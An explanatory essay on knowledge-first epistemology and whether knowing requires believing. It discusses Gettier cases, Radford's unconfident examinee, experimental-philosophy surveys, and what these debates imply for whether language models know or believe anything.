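# Knowledge-First Epistemology and Knowledge Without Belief in AI Systems

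## What it means to put knowledge before belief

Knowledge-first epistemology takes knowledge as basic and uses it to explain belief, evidence, assertion and action. This reverses the familiar approach, which starts from belief and asks what must be added to it to get knowledge. The leading defender of knowledge-first epistemology is the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, author of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Philosophers have separately debated, since at least the 1960s, whether a person can know something without believing it. Both debates now also apply to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People readily say that these systems know the capital of France, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the systems believe anything.

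### Knowledge as a kind of belief

Knowledge here means propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Knowing who won an election also counts, because it amounts to knowing that a certain candidate won. Being acquainted with a person or a city is a different kind of knowledge, and many philosophers say the same of knowing how to ride a bicycle. The general form of propositional knowledge is "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is what S knows.

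What philosophers call the traditional analysis breaks this into three conditions. S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p; and
3. S has justification for believing that p.

The traditional analysis of knowledge is usually called "justified true belief" for short. "Traditional" is a generous label because, according to the January 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), it is "a bit of a convenient fiction" that philosophers ever widely accepted the analysis, and it was spelled out mostly by its twentieth-century attackers.

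The truth condition makes "know" a factive verb, one that applies only to truths. Nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued that "know" is not factive, based on how people ordinarily use the word. For example, fans who left a match early may say they "knew" the home team would lose, even though it won in the final seconds. Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration. If they are right, a chatbot that confidently gives a false answer does not know that answer, whatever its internal state.

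The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if it does. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier (1963) described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's justified belief is therefore true only by luck, and few people would call it knowledge.

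Philosophers spent decades looking for a fourth condition that would rule out Gettier's cases, and no proposal has won wide acceptance. But the cases show only that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge, and give no reason to think that any of them is unnecessary. Most philosophers kept the second condition, belief, which amounts to the entailment thesis: necessarily, whoever knows that p believes that p. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes this link between knowledge and belief as "almost universally accepted".

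"Belief" here means outright belief, which is more than thinking something likely. A supporter who considers the home team favourites but thinks they may well lose does not believe outright that they will win. Gettier gave three versions of the belief condition, using "believes", "accepts" and "is sure that", and later writers have mostly treated them as interchangeable.

Some apparent counterexamples to the view that knowledge requires belief are easy to answer. A man who comes home to find his house burned down may say "I don't believe it", but when he phones his insurance company he shows that he does. Colin Radford's 1966 case, in which a hesitant examinee keeps giving correct answers that he thinks are guesses, is much harder to dismiss. Maria Rosa Antognazza went further than Radford and argued that knowing and believing exclude each other, because belief by its nature concerns what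 one does not directly apprehend, though few epistemologists have followed her.

Beliefs can be occurrent or dispositional. An occurrent belief is a thought that someone consciously endorses at the moment, while a dispositional belief is information held in mind and available for endorsement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He seldom thinks about it, but he still believes it the rest of the time, even when he is asleep. This distinction answers another easy objection to the entailment thesis, that sleeping people know their own names without having any conscious belief about them. They still have the belief dispositionally.

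A language model stores information that lies idle until someone types a question. Whether it has dispositional beliefs, as a sleeper does, depends on what counts as an occurrent belief. A disposition requires some circumstances in which it would show itself. For example, we can say that someone runs a six-minute mile only if they would actually run one under some conditions. If an occurrent belief has to be a conscious thought, and a model never has conscious thoughts, then it has no dispositional beliefs of this kind either. But some philosophers hold that a belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves a stored representation and uses it in reasoning or planning, which a model might do without being conscious.

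### Why it is unclear whether language models believe anything

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output. Developers first train it on next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might follow. After "To be or not to", for example, it should learn to give "be" a high probability. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the result as a capable completion engine of little practical use, because it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on example prompts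 with suitable replies, and then on human rankings of its answers, which favour the helpful, honest and harmless ones.

Nobody writes beliefs into the system at either stage. Whether it acquires them anyway is disputed, and sceptics doubt it for several reasons.

The oldest argument is that a system that has only processed text has learned which words follow which, but nothing about what the words stand for. Millière and Buckner warn against a careless version of this argument, which they call the redescription fallacy. It concludes that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, the model does nothing else. The training objective shaped the system but does not fully describe what the system does, and post-training adds other objectives.

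Hofweber and colleagues grant that models represent the world but argue that this is not enough for belief. The standard of correctness for belief is truth. If I falsely believe that I am head chef at a French restaurant, my belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining it. The internal states of a model trained only on next-token prediction seem to be judged instead by how well they help the model match its training text. An inaccurate but simple picture of the world would meet that standard if it made the text easier to predict. On this argument, such a model has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues accept that post-training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the internal states are for, and those states can then become beliefs. This is reasonable, though raters can only reward what they take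 to be true.

A third ground is instability. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes models' beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. A change in the prompt easily alters them, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An observer may then be unable to tell whether an answer reflects what the model takes to be true or what its character would say.

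These questions depend on what belief is, which philosophers dispute. Representationalists look for an internal representation that plays the right role in reasoning and action. For some dispositionalists, believing p includes being disposed to private reactions, such as feeling surprised when p turns out false, so a system without feelings would fit their account poorly. Interpretationists, following Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to the system makes sense of its behaviour. The same model could pass the interpretationist test and fail the other two.

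The interpretationist test is the easiest to run, and the newest evidence suggests that highly capable models do well on it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to infer the model's degree of belief, as a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse.

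This considerably weakens the complaint about instability, at least for the best models and for yes-or-no questions of this kind. It cannot persuade someone who thinks belief takes more than predictable behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder explicitly leave open whether the interpretationist is right about the nature of belief. They also found that a model's inferred beliefs shift as it reasons, so it is sometimes more useful to assign a belief to one running conversation than to the model as a whole. Sceptics have no conclusive argument either. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies for debunking the idea that models have minds and finds neither decisive, largely because both tend to assume their own conclusions.

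### Three claims in tension

Many people who work with language models would find each of the following claims plausible:

1. Language models know many facts.
2. Knowing entails believing.
3. It is an open question whether language models believe anything.

Nobody can be confident of claims 1 and 2 and consistently treat claim 3 as true. If models know many facts, and whoever knows a fact believes it, then models believe many things, which answers the question in claim 3. The claims do not strictly contradict one another, since people can go on disputing a question whose answer follows from things they accept.

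The point also holds for degrees of confidence. Let K be the statement that a certain model knows something, and B the statement that it believes something. If K entails B, then the probability of K can be no higher than the probability of B:

P(K) ≤ P(B)

Someone who gives even odds on models having beliefs can therefore be at most 50 per cent confident that models know anything. This assumes that "believe" means the same thing in claims 2 and 3. If knowing requires only an undemanding sort of belief, and the open question concerns a richer sort, the conflict disappears.

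Those who give up claim 1 deny that models know things in the proper sense. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences, and that a simple question-answering system built around it has no beliefs, properly speaking. This position also gives up claim 3, since it answers the question of belief in the negative. The argument from sequence prediction looks very much like the redescription fallacy, but there are other grounds for doubting claim 1. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on whether language models can really be said to know anything. They also compared the way language researchers talk about knowledge with the standard philosophical definitions, and found inconsistencies and gaps. A researcher who reports that a model "knows"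 a fact may therefore not mean what claim 1 says.

Others keep claims 1 and 2 and accept that models have beliefs, which settles the question in claim 3. The most direct argument infers a model's beliefs from its knowledge, but Hofweber and colleagues set out this argument and reject it as too simple. According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start instead from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions, and argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions.

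The remaining option is to give up claim 2 and say that models know things whether or not they believe them. Few writers say this outright. *Epistemology in the age of large language models* comes close by crediting models with a form of knowledge that may not qualify as justified true belief. But a state can fail to meet that standard because it lacks justification, and only a lack of belief bears on claim 2.

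Saying that models have knowledge in a weaker sense of the word does not help, for the same reason. Some philosophers recognise such a sense. A teacher asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, for example, may count everyone who answers "Vienna" without asking what justifies their answers. A language model would pass that test. But defenders of the weak sense usually define it as true belief without justification, so knowledge in this sense still requires belief, the condition that causes the difficulty. Whether a model that produces the word "Vienna" believes anything about Austria remains an open question.

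### Two theses that are easy to confuse

"Putting knowledge before belief" can mean two things. One is the knowledge-first thesis, that knowledge is more basic than belief, so we should explain belief in terms of knowledge and not the other way round. The other is that knowledge can exist without belief, which contradicts the entailment thesis. Both claims conflict with the traditional analysis, but neither implies the other.

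Williamson thinks it is a mistake to analyse knowledge into more basic ingredients, but he accepts that whoever knows something believes it. These views are compatible. Every dog is necessarily an animal, but it does not follow that we can define a dog as an animal plus some further ingredient that we could specify without mentioning dogs, or that we must understand animals in general before we can understand dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge points out that the knowledge-first project is consistent with the old ideas that knowledge entails truth, belief and justification. Williamson denies that these three conditions add up to an account of what knowledge is.

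One can also hold the second thesis without the first. Suppose someone proposes that S knows that p if and only if p is true, S has stored the information that p, and S acquired it by a reliable process. Like traditional analyses, this proposal defines knowledge in terms of simpler parts, so it does not treat knowledge as basic. Belief is not one of those parts, so the proposal allows knowledge without belief if information can be stored without being believed. Radford's case is likewise an objection to one condition on knowledge, not to the project of analysing knowledge.

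The two theses have different implications for language models. Knowledge without belief would let someone affirm claim 1 and still leave claim 3 open. Knowledge-first epistemology does not justify this combination, and Williamson's version rules it out, because a model that knows something thereby believes it. Knowledge-first epistemology instead changes the order of inquiry. On the traditional analysis, belief is part of knowledge, so showing that a model knows something requires showing, among other things, that it believes it. If knowledge is more basic than belief, one can begin by asking what the model knows, and a good case that it knows something would itself be a reason to think that it has beliefs.

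## The unconfident examinee and the claim that knowing requires believing

The best-known argument against the entailment thesis concerns a man who gets a date right while thinking he is only guessing. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, trace the idea to a 1952 remark by the philosopher A. D. Woozley. Woozley pointed out that if being sure were necessary for knowing, examiners would have credited many candidates in oral examinations with knowledge the candidates lacked. The remark was about certainty, and a candidate who is unsure of an answer may still believe it. In 1966 Colin Radford turned the idea into an argument about belief.

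### Radford's case

In *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Ambardekar retells the story. Jean, a French Canadian, sincerely says that he knows no English history. Tom quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603. When Tom tells him that this answer is right, Jean supposes that he might have "picked that up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere".

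The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603.
2. Jean does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603.
3. So someone can know something without believing it, and the entailment thesis is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because the thesis is that knowing requires believing, and a single exception refutes it. The dispute is over whether Jean knows the date and whether he fails to believe it.

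In 1990 Radford summed up his reason for saying that Jean knows: "He remembers, so he knows." He meant that Jean can give the right answers, and does so because he learned and retained them, not by luck. The right year is hard to guess, so it is reasonable to suppose that some trace of an old lesson produced the answer. Williamson also holds that anyone who remembers that something is so knows that it is so. But an opponent can accept that a trace produced Jean's answer and still deny that Jean remembers that Elizabeth died in 1603, since he cannot tell the date from a guess.

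Radford said little to show that Jean lacks the belief, presumably because he thought Jean's behaviour made it plain.

This is a better argument than one philosophers drew from the remark "I don't believe it, I know it". Most now think the speaker means that they don't merely believe it. Rose and Schaffer compare "I don't have some of the money, I have all of the money", which does not imply that someone can have all the money without having some.

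### Does the examinee know?

Keith Lehrer (1968) and Roy Sorensen (1982) agreed that the examinee does not believe the answer, and concluded that he does not know it either. If their only reason is the missing belief, they are assuming the thesis in dispute, that knowing requires believing. Lehrer also gave a general argument that knowledge entails belief, but according to *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel 2010), one of its premises assumes what his opponents deny.

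There are other reasons to doubt that Jean knows. Someone who has a correct date in their head, but cannot tell whether they remember it or are making it up, seems not to know the date. Jean also gets half his answers wrong, so Tom would be unwise to rely on him. Still, requiring people to be able to tell whether their information is correct is demanding. Small children could hardly do this, yet we ordinarily say that they know where the biscuits are.

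Ambardekar poses a dilemma about Jean's doubts. If Jean has good reason for them, that reason undermines his evidence, and he does not know. If he has no reason for them, he is irrational, perhaps because of a deeper fault in his thinking, and it is hard to credit him with knowledge. Jean does have a reason, because he does not remember ever studying the subject.

The dilemma has much less force against a later version of the case. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel replaced Jean with Kate, who has gone over the date many times for a history exam and recited it to a friend a few hours earlier. While she waits for it to come back to her, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" as a guess. She has little reason to think this date wrong, and a minute of panic is hardly a deep fault in her thinking. Most people surveyed say she knows the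 answer. Kate is therefore a better candidate than Jean for someone who knows without believing.

In 1969, David Armstrong thought Radford's case too unclear to test any analysis of knowledge. He recommended developing a theory of knowledge and belief from more secure evidence, then seeing what it implied about Jean. Radford replied in 1988 that perhaps the case was clear after all. He suggested that other philosophers had learned the traditional analysis from too narrow a range of examples. Rose and Schaffer count Williamson among those who side with Armstrong on this point.

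Armstrong's advice is sensible if the thesis has good support from elsewhere. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel complain that it rarely gets any. Defenders mostly treat it as obvious and wait for counterexamples, and if they can dismiss every unclear case, they may never have to accept one. Rose and Schaffer do offer a theoretical reason. They argue that knowledge involves a fit between mind and world, and that a mind that does not believe a truth fails to fit the world in that respect. But information a person has stored without believing it could also fit the world, so this argument does not show that the state that fits must be belief.

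### Does the examinee believe?

Armstrong also suggested that the examinee may have two conflicting beliefs, that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not. On his account, we correctly notice the second belief but wrongly infer that the examinee lacks the first. In *Knowing Without Believing* (2011), a later draft of their paper, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that the people they surveyed may have made this inference.

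The suggestion fits Jean, who thinks his answers are wrong, better than Kate, who goes blank. Even in Jean's case, it does not explain why we should credit him with believing the correct date. Jonathan Cohen had begun to explain this in 1966 by distinguishing short-term from long-term criteria for belief. The examinee seems not to believe the answer if we consider only her behaviour in the moment, but she may well believe it if we consider her behaviour over a longer period.

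In a fuller reply, Rose and Schaffer argue that Kate has a dispositional belief. They agree that she has no occurrent belief, since she consciously endorses nothing. But knowledge does not require occurrent belief, since people still know things while they are asleep. The details that make Kate seem not to believe, such as her loss of confidence and her feeling that she is guessing, all concern her experience at the time.

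They give three reasons to think that Kate has the dispositional belief. She stored the date in memory when she studied, and a moment of panic has presumably not erased it. She also gets the answer right, and not by accident, so she seems to be relying on the memory without noticing. Finally, her situation fits a pattern in which something interferes with a disposition without removing it.

Philosophers once commonly explained dispositions with simple conditionals. On this view, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. By a similar test, Kate does not believe the date, because she fails to endorse the answer when she reads the question. But Mark Johnston pointed out in 1992 that a fragile glass may survive a blow if it is carefully packed. The packing masks the fragility without removing it. Rose and Schaffer argue that panic masks Kate's belief in the same way. They add that the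 simple analysis was standard when philosophers first debated Radford's case, which may help explain why some of them found the case convincing.

The comparison with the glass answers an objection but gives little support of its own. A packed glass that survives a blow might be unbreakable, but we call it fragile because of what we know about the glass itself. In Kate's case, the equivalent evidence has to come from her stored memory and her correct answer.

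That evidence is a problem for Radford. He says that the examinee knows because the date stuck in her memory and produced her answer. He has no reason to say that she knows unless this happened, and if it did, Rose and Schaffer have most of what they need to say that she believes.

The reply is less convincing about Jean. Kate will probably recall the date once she calms down, but Jean is not panicking and would keep doubting his answer until someone confirmed it, so it is hard to say what is masking his belief. If merely having the date stored counts as believing it, then "dispositional belief" no longer means information available for him to endorse.

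Ambardekar tries to avoid the reply with a new example. Saraswati is taking a history exam, and her textbooks never gave the year of Elizabeth's death. One said that Elizabeth died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada. Another said that Samuel de Champlain sailed there a year before the 1604 treaty between England and Spain. Saraswati recalls that a statue of Champlain in Quebec has the word "Père" on it, which suggests that he is the "Father of New France". She cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones, so she suspends judgement. With a minute left, she writes "1603". Her conscious reasoning fully explains her answer, so nobody needs to suppose that a hidden belief guided her.

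The difficulty is that it is not clear that Saraswati knows the date. Ambardekar describes her evidence as barely sufficient for knowledge, and she has deliberately not drawn the conclusion. It seems more natural to say that she could have known the date if she had made up her mind. Ambardekar also accepts that, on at least one account of belief, Saraswati has something short of full belief rather than no belief at all.

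### Knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency

Those who reject the entailment thesis need some other account of how knowledge and belief are related. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take theirs from Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. Having a capacity means being able to get something right, while having a tendency means regularly behaving in a certain way, whether or not the result is right. Joseph Margolis, unlike Ryle, concluded in 1973 that people can have the capacity without the tendency.

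On the capacity-tendency account, a person knows a fact if they have the information stored and can use it to guide what they do. Believing it requires using it with some consistency. A person can therefore know something without believing it, just as someone may be able to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel give the example of a driver who has read that a bridge is closed but, absorbed in his music, drives towards it anyway. He can use the information but is not using it now. Kate likewise has the date stored and can use it, but her panic disrupts the wider pattern of thought and action that belief would involve.

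Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel agree with Rose and Schaffer that Kate has stored the date and that it leads her to the right answer. Rose and Schaffer think this is enough for belief of the relevant kind, while Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think it is enough for knowledge but not for belief.

They suggest that Kate's mixed dispositions may make hers an "in-between" case, in which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she believes the date. They also allow that nobody can have the capacity without at least a little of the tendency. Treating the case as in-between would explain why Armstrong found it unclear, but it weakens the argument. If it is indeterminate whether Kate believes the date, it is also indeterminate whether she knows it without believing it. The case would then be a reason to doubt the thesis, but not a definite exception to it.

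### How little confidence does knowing require?

Panic and poor recall complicate the cases of Kate and Jean. Holguín (2021), in *Knowledge by Constraint*, describes a case that involves neither. Peggy and Pete have each bought and memorised a set of exam answers from Roger, a corrupt teaching assistant. Just before the exam, Roger tells them that one set is for the wrong exam, but he doesn't know whose. The two sets disagree on every question. For example, Peggy's answer for the year the Berlin Wall fell is 1989, and Pete's is 1991.

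Peggy can naturally say "One of us knows the answer" or "If my answers are good, I know the answer". Once Roger finds out that Pete had the wrong set, he can say that Peggy knows the answer. Yet a rational Peggy gives her answer no more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. She would not assert it or bet on it at worse than even odds, and she would not be surprised to learn that it was wrong. Her doubt is reasonable, so nobody can dismiss it as passing panic.

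Holguín finds the same way of talking outside exams, which counts against the suggestion that "knows the answer" in an exam means only "can answer correctly". If an employer has given one of two colleagues the wrong room for a meeting, either can say "One of us knows where to go". People also speak loosely when they say they "knew" something that turned out to be false, describing how things seemed from someone's point of view. Holguín argues that such loose talk cannot explain Peggy's case, because her point of view is the same as ours in every way that matters.

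Holguín concludes that what counts as "knowing" changes with context. The context raises a yes-or-no question, here whether Peggy has the good answers, and we treat its true answer as given. Let E be the set of possibilities compatible with everything Peggy knows in the ordinary sense, A the set in which the question has its true answer, and P the set in which the Wall fell in 1989. "Peggy knows that the Wall fell in 1989" is true in that context only if

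E ∩ A ⊆ P

that is, only if the Wall fell in 1989 in every possibility that belongs to both E and A. Peggy passes this test, because she knows that if her answers are good, the Wall fell in 1989.

The test alone is too easy to pass. If the context raised the question of whether the Wall fell in 1989, Peggy would also count as knowing that she has the good answers, which sounds wrong. Holguín therefore adds that people must think whatever they know, and suggests that to think something is to have it as one's best guess. Peggy gives 1989 a probability of one half and each of the other three options one sixth, so 1989 is her best guess. She has no best guess about who has the good answers, because she and Pete are equally likely to have them.

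Holguín also accepts that whoever thinks something believes it, so the example is compatible with the entailment thesis. It suggests that belief can be very weak, and that people can believe things they don't consider more likely than not. Jean might have a belief of this kind too. He could think that 1603 is more likely than any other year but still probably wrong.

Holguín's repair does not fit one of his own variations, in which 1,000 students have different answer sheets and a question has 1,000 possible answers. If every sheet gives a different answer, Peggy has no reason to prefer hers, and so has no best guess. Yet Holguín finds it just as natural to say that she knows the answer if her sheet is the good one.

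Baumann (2017), in *Knowledge Requires Belief*, also separates weaker from stronger belief, but by degree of conviction. Let c be how strongly someone is convinced of something. We ordinarily say that they believe it only if c is above a threshold T_B. Knowing it requires c to be above another threshold, T_K, which may be lower when the person's evidence or training is especially good. A well-prepared but nervous pupil who hesitantly gives the right answer about the structure of DNA may fall between the two:

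T_K < c < T_B

Such a pupil knows the answer but does not believe it in the ordinary sense. He still has what Baumann calls "belief for knowledge", which is conviction above T_K. The entailment thesis can therefore be true of belief for knowledge but false of ordinary belief.

This works well for the nervous pupil, and perhaps for Kate. It does not help with Jean, because Baumann assumes that neither threshold can fall below 50 per cent, and Jean thinks his own answer is probably wrong. Baumann would have to say that Jean does not know the date. Jean could still count as believing his answer on Holguín's weaker notion of belief.

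### What would refute the entailment thesis?

A successful counterexample would need someone who clearly knows something but clearly lacks whatever kind of belief the thesis requires, and it is difficult to meet both conditions. A hesitant answer counts as knowledge rather than luck because the person has kept the information and it guides the answer. The more clearly a story establishes this, as Kate's does, the more reason a defender of the thesis has to say that the person has a belief. When it is less clear that retained information guides the answer, as in Jean's case, it is also less clear that the person knows.

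The critic therefore also needs an independent reason to think that belief requires more than this. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *problematizing b condition on knowledge*, suggests that believing something normally means living as though it were true, but that we may credit people with knowledge by a much lower standard, especially when we want to hold them responsible for ignoring information they had. A defender can accept this and reply that the entailment thesis was only ever about a weaker kind of belief.

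Schwitzgebel himself accepts that knowing a fact requires some psychological connection to it, "broadly like a belief condition". Different philosophers have taken this connection to be a capacity to act on the information, its availability to the mind, or a disposition to assent to it. If any of these counts as belief, the thesis that knowing requires believing may be true in a weak form even if it is false for belief in Schwitzgebel's more demanding sense. Someone who says that a language model knows an answer it does not give, but leaves open whether it believes that answer, would then have to mean belief in Schwitzgebel's sense.

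## Experiments on whether people attribute knowledge without belief

Radford thought the dispute about his examinee depended on when English speakers would say that someone knows something. Many of his opponents agreed, but for more than forty years both sides relied on their own sense of what speakers would say. Experimental philosophers, who test claims about ordinary judgements, then began surveying people. If ordinary speakers use "know" and "believe" in line with the entailment thesis, hardly anyone should say that a person knows something and deny that the person believes it.

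### Five stories

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wrote five stories and showed them to passers-by on the campus of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question. For each story, thirty people said whether the main character knew a certain fact, and another thirty said whether the character believed it.

The characters include Kate, the panicking examinee, and Ben, the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed. Juliet is a professor who sincerely says that student athletes are as capable as anyone else, and has seen the marks that prove it, but keeps treating them as less intelligent. Jamie has just watched a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps, and cries out when her friend turns on the kitchen tap. Tim has overheard his wife telling another man that she loves him, but insists that she would never cheat.

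| Character | Fact in question | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie | Only water would come out | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet | The athletes are as capable as the others | 63% | 23% |
| Ben | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Tim | His wife is cheating | 87% | 67% |
| All five | | 77% | 41% |

The gap is statistically significant for Kate, Jamie and Juliet. For Ben and Tim it could be due to chance.

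Since nobody answered both questions, these figures do not directly show anyone ascribing knowledge while denying belief. But they do imply a minimum. Let K be the share of people who say that the character knows, and B the share who say that the character believes. If the two groups are alike, then

share who would say "knows but does not believe" ≥ K − B

For Kate the minimum is 87 − 37, or 50 per cent, but this is a rough estimate because each group had only thirty people.

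Two further stories count against the explanation that people avoid "believes" when the stronger word "knows" applies, as they avoid "some" when they mean "all". In one, a man watches a tree fall in his garden, and nearly everyone said that he both knew and believed it had fallen. In the other, Kate writes 1613, which is the wrong date. Only 27 per cent said she believed that date was right, even though "knows" did not apply.

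Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also asked forty people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and twenty-one said yes. The researchers cautiously concluded that perhaps half of ordinary speakers share their view. They aimed only to show that the view is not clearly counterintuitive, so that defenders of the entailment thesis would have to argue for the thesis.

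### Asking the same people both questions

Rose and Schaffer, who defend the thesis, first strengthened the evidence against it. They asked each person both questions about Kate, varying the order. Just over half said that she knew the date but did not believe it, very close to the minimum implied by the earlier survey. To check whether people were describing the situation as Kate would see it, they also asked whether she "actually" knew and "actually" believed. Half still gave the same combination of answers.

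They then reworded the question about belief. They held that Kate had a dispositional belief masked by her panic, so they asked whether she still believed the date in the sense of having it stored in memory, whether or not she could recall it. The most common answer, given by 61 per cent, was now that she both knew and believed the date. With a similar rewording, 63 per cent gave that answer about Jamie.

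This wording comes close to supplying the answer. Even people who agree with Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel that storing the date is not enough for belief could answer yes, because the question tells them how to understand "believe". The philosopher Joshua Knobe raised a similar worry with Rose and Schaffer, who responded with a subtler test. They added a character called Dave, who studied with Kate but is asleep in bed during the exam, and first asked whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. 83 per cent said yes. They then asked about Kate, using the plain word "believe". Of the 35 people who said that Kate knew, only 10 denied that she believed, compared with 18 out of 28 in the version without Dave.

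This is the best evidence for their reply, because the question about Kate doesn't define belief for the reader. Its weakness is that someone who has just granted a belief to a sleeping man may feel it would be inconsistent to refuse one to Kate, who is awake and writing down the right answer.

Participants in a third version judged whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, and 55 per cent said that she both knew it and was disposed to believe it. But being disposed to believe something may not amount to believing it. A juror who will believe that the defendant is guilty once she hears the evidence may already be disposed to believe it, but she does not believe it yet.

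Rose and Schaffer can also explain the original numbers fairly well. Suppose half of the people surveyed took "believe" to mean a conscious thought and said that Kate had none, while the other half took it to mean stored information and ascribed belief whenever they ascribed knowledge. If 87 per cent say she knows, about 44 per cent should say she believes, and 37 per cent actually did. In each of the reworded surveys, roughly 20 per cent still said the character knew but did not believe. Rose and Schaffer suspect that most of this is noise, because other unusual combinations of answers were about as common.

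Rose and Schaffer treat Juliet differently, since she is not suffering from a passing panic. People are more likely to say that someone knew something when that person has behaved badly, and Juliet is prejudiced, so Rose and Schaffer replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks it is Saturday but goes through her usual Wednesday routine. Answers were divided, and the largest group, 37 per cent, said that the professor neither knew nor believed that it was Wednesday. But the new story also changed the evidence. Juliet has studied the evidence and accepts what it shows, while the professor has a broken phone that shows the day as Saturday, so it is not surprising that fewer people credited the professor with knowledge. Rose and Schaffer acknowledge that if the moral effect reflects how people properly use "know", and is not a bias, Juliet may be a new kind of counterexample.

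### The dog, the student, God and the cash register

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, looked for cases in which panic or masking could not explain why people attribute knowledge without belief. Their stories featured a border collie, a physics student, God and a cash register. They treated the result as possible noise if 20 per cent or less of the answers attributed knowledge without belief.

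The collie, Cassie, barks four times when someone asks her what two plus two is. According to Buckwalter, Rose and Turri's *Belief through Thick and Thin* (2015), a reply to these experiments, 28 per cent of people said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. The student, Karen, grew up with parents who taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still holds that the earth does not go round the sun, but when her physics exam asks whether it does, she answers "true" and gets full marks. In her case, 46 per cent said that she knows the earth goes round the sun but does not believe it, and 85 per cent of those who thought she knew it denied that she believed it. For God, separate groups answered the questions about knowledge and belief, and 73 per cent of those asked about belief said that God believes.

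Murray and colleagues explain these answers with what they call the conviction account, on which believing something requires mental assent but knowing it does not. They leave open what assent involves, which might be a feeling of conviction or explicit reflection. Karen has learned the right answer without assenting to it, and a dog may be unable to assent to anything. Murray and colleagues also argue that the capacity-tendency account does not fit their results. Cassie is a problem for that account because she gives the right answer whenever someone asks, so she seems to have the tendency as well as the capacity. God is a harder case for the conviction account, because it is not obvious why an all-knowing being would lack conviction.

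Cassie can use what she has learned, and participants were not asked about a particular moment when her mind was blank. Murray and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that people were denying only occurrent belief. The results for Karen were the most striking, but they are harder to interpret. In her story, she "accepts" her parents' teaching and "holds" that the earth does not go round the sun, so readers are almost told that she does not believe it does. It is much less clear whether she knows that it does. When Buckwalter and colleagues repeated the survey, the most common response, at 52 per cent, was that she neither knows nor believes it.

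They did not repeat the cash-register story. They thought it raised deep questions about what counts as thinking, and that it was unclear what people mean when they say a machine knows something.

### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter and colleagues propose that "believe" has two ordinary senses. A thin belief that p requires only that one represents p as true and stores it as information. A thick belief also requires something more, such as being glad that p is true, openly affirming it or acting on it. They imagine a politician, Michael, who can explain in detail why helping the poor matters, but does nothing when a vote on aid legislation comes up. He has only a thin belief that the legislation is important.

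This distinction is independent of the one between occurrent and dispositional belief. Someone asleep may have a thick belief or a merely thin one, depending on what they are disposed to feel and do. Buckwalter and colleagues hold that knowledge entails thin belief, and that people who said Karen knew but did not believe were thinking of thick belief.

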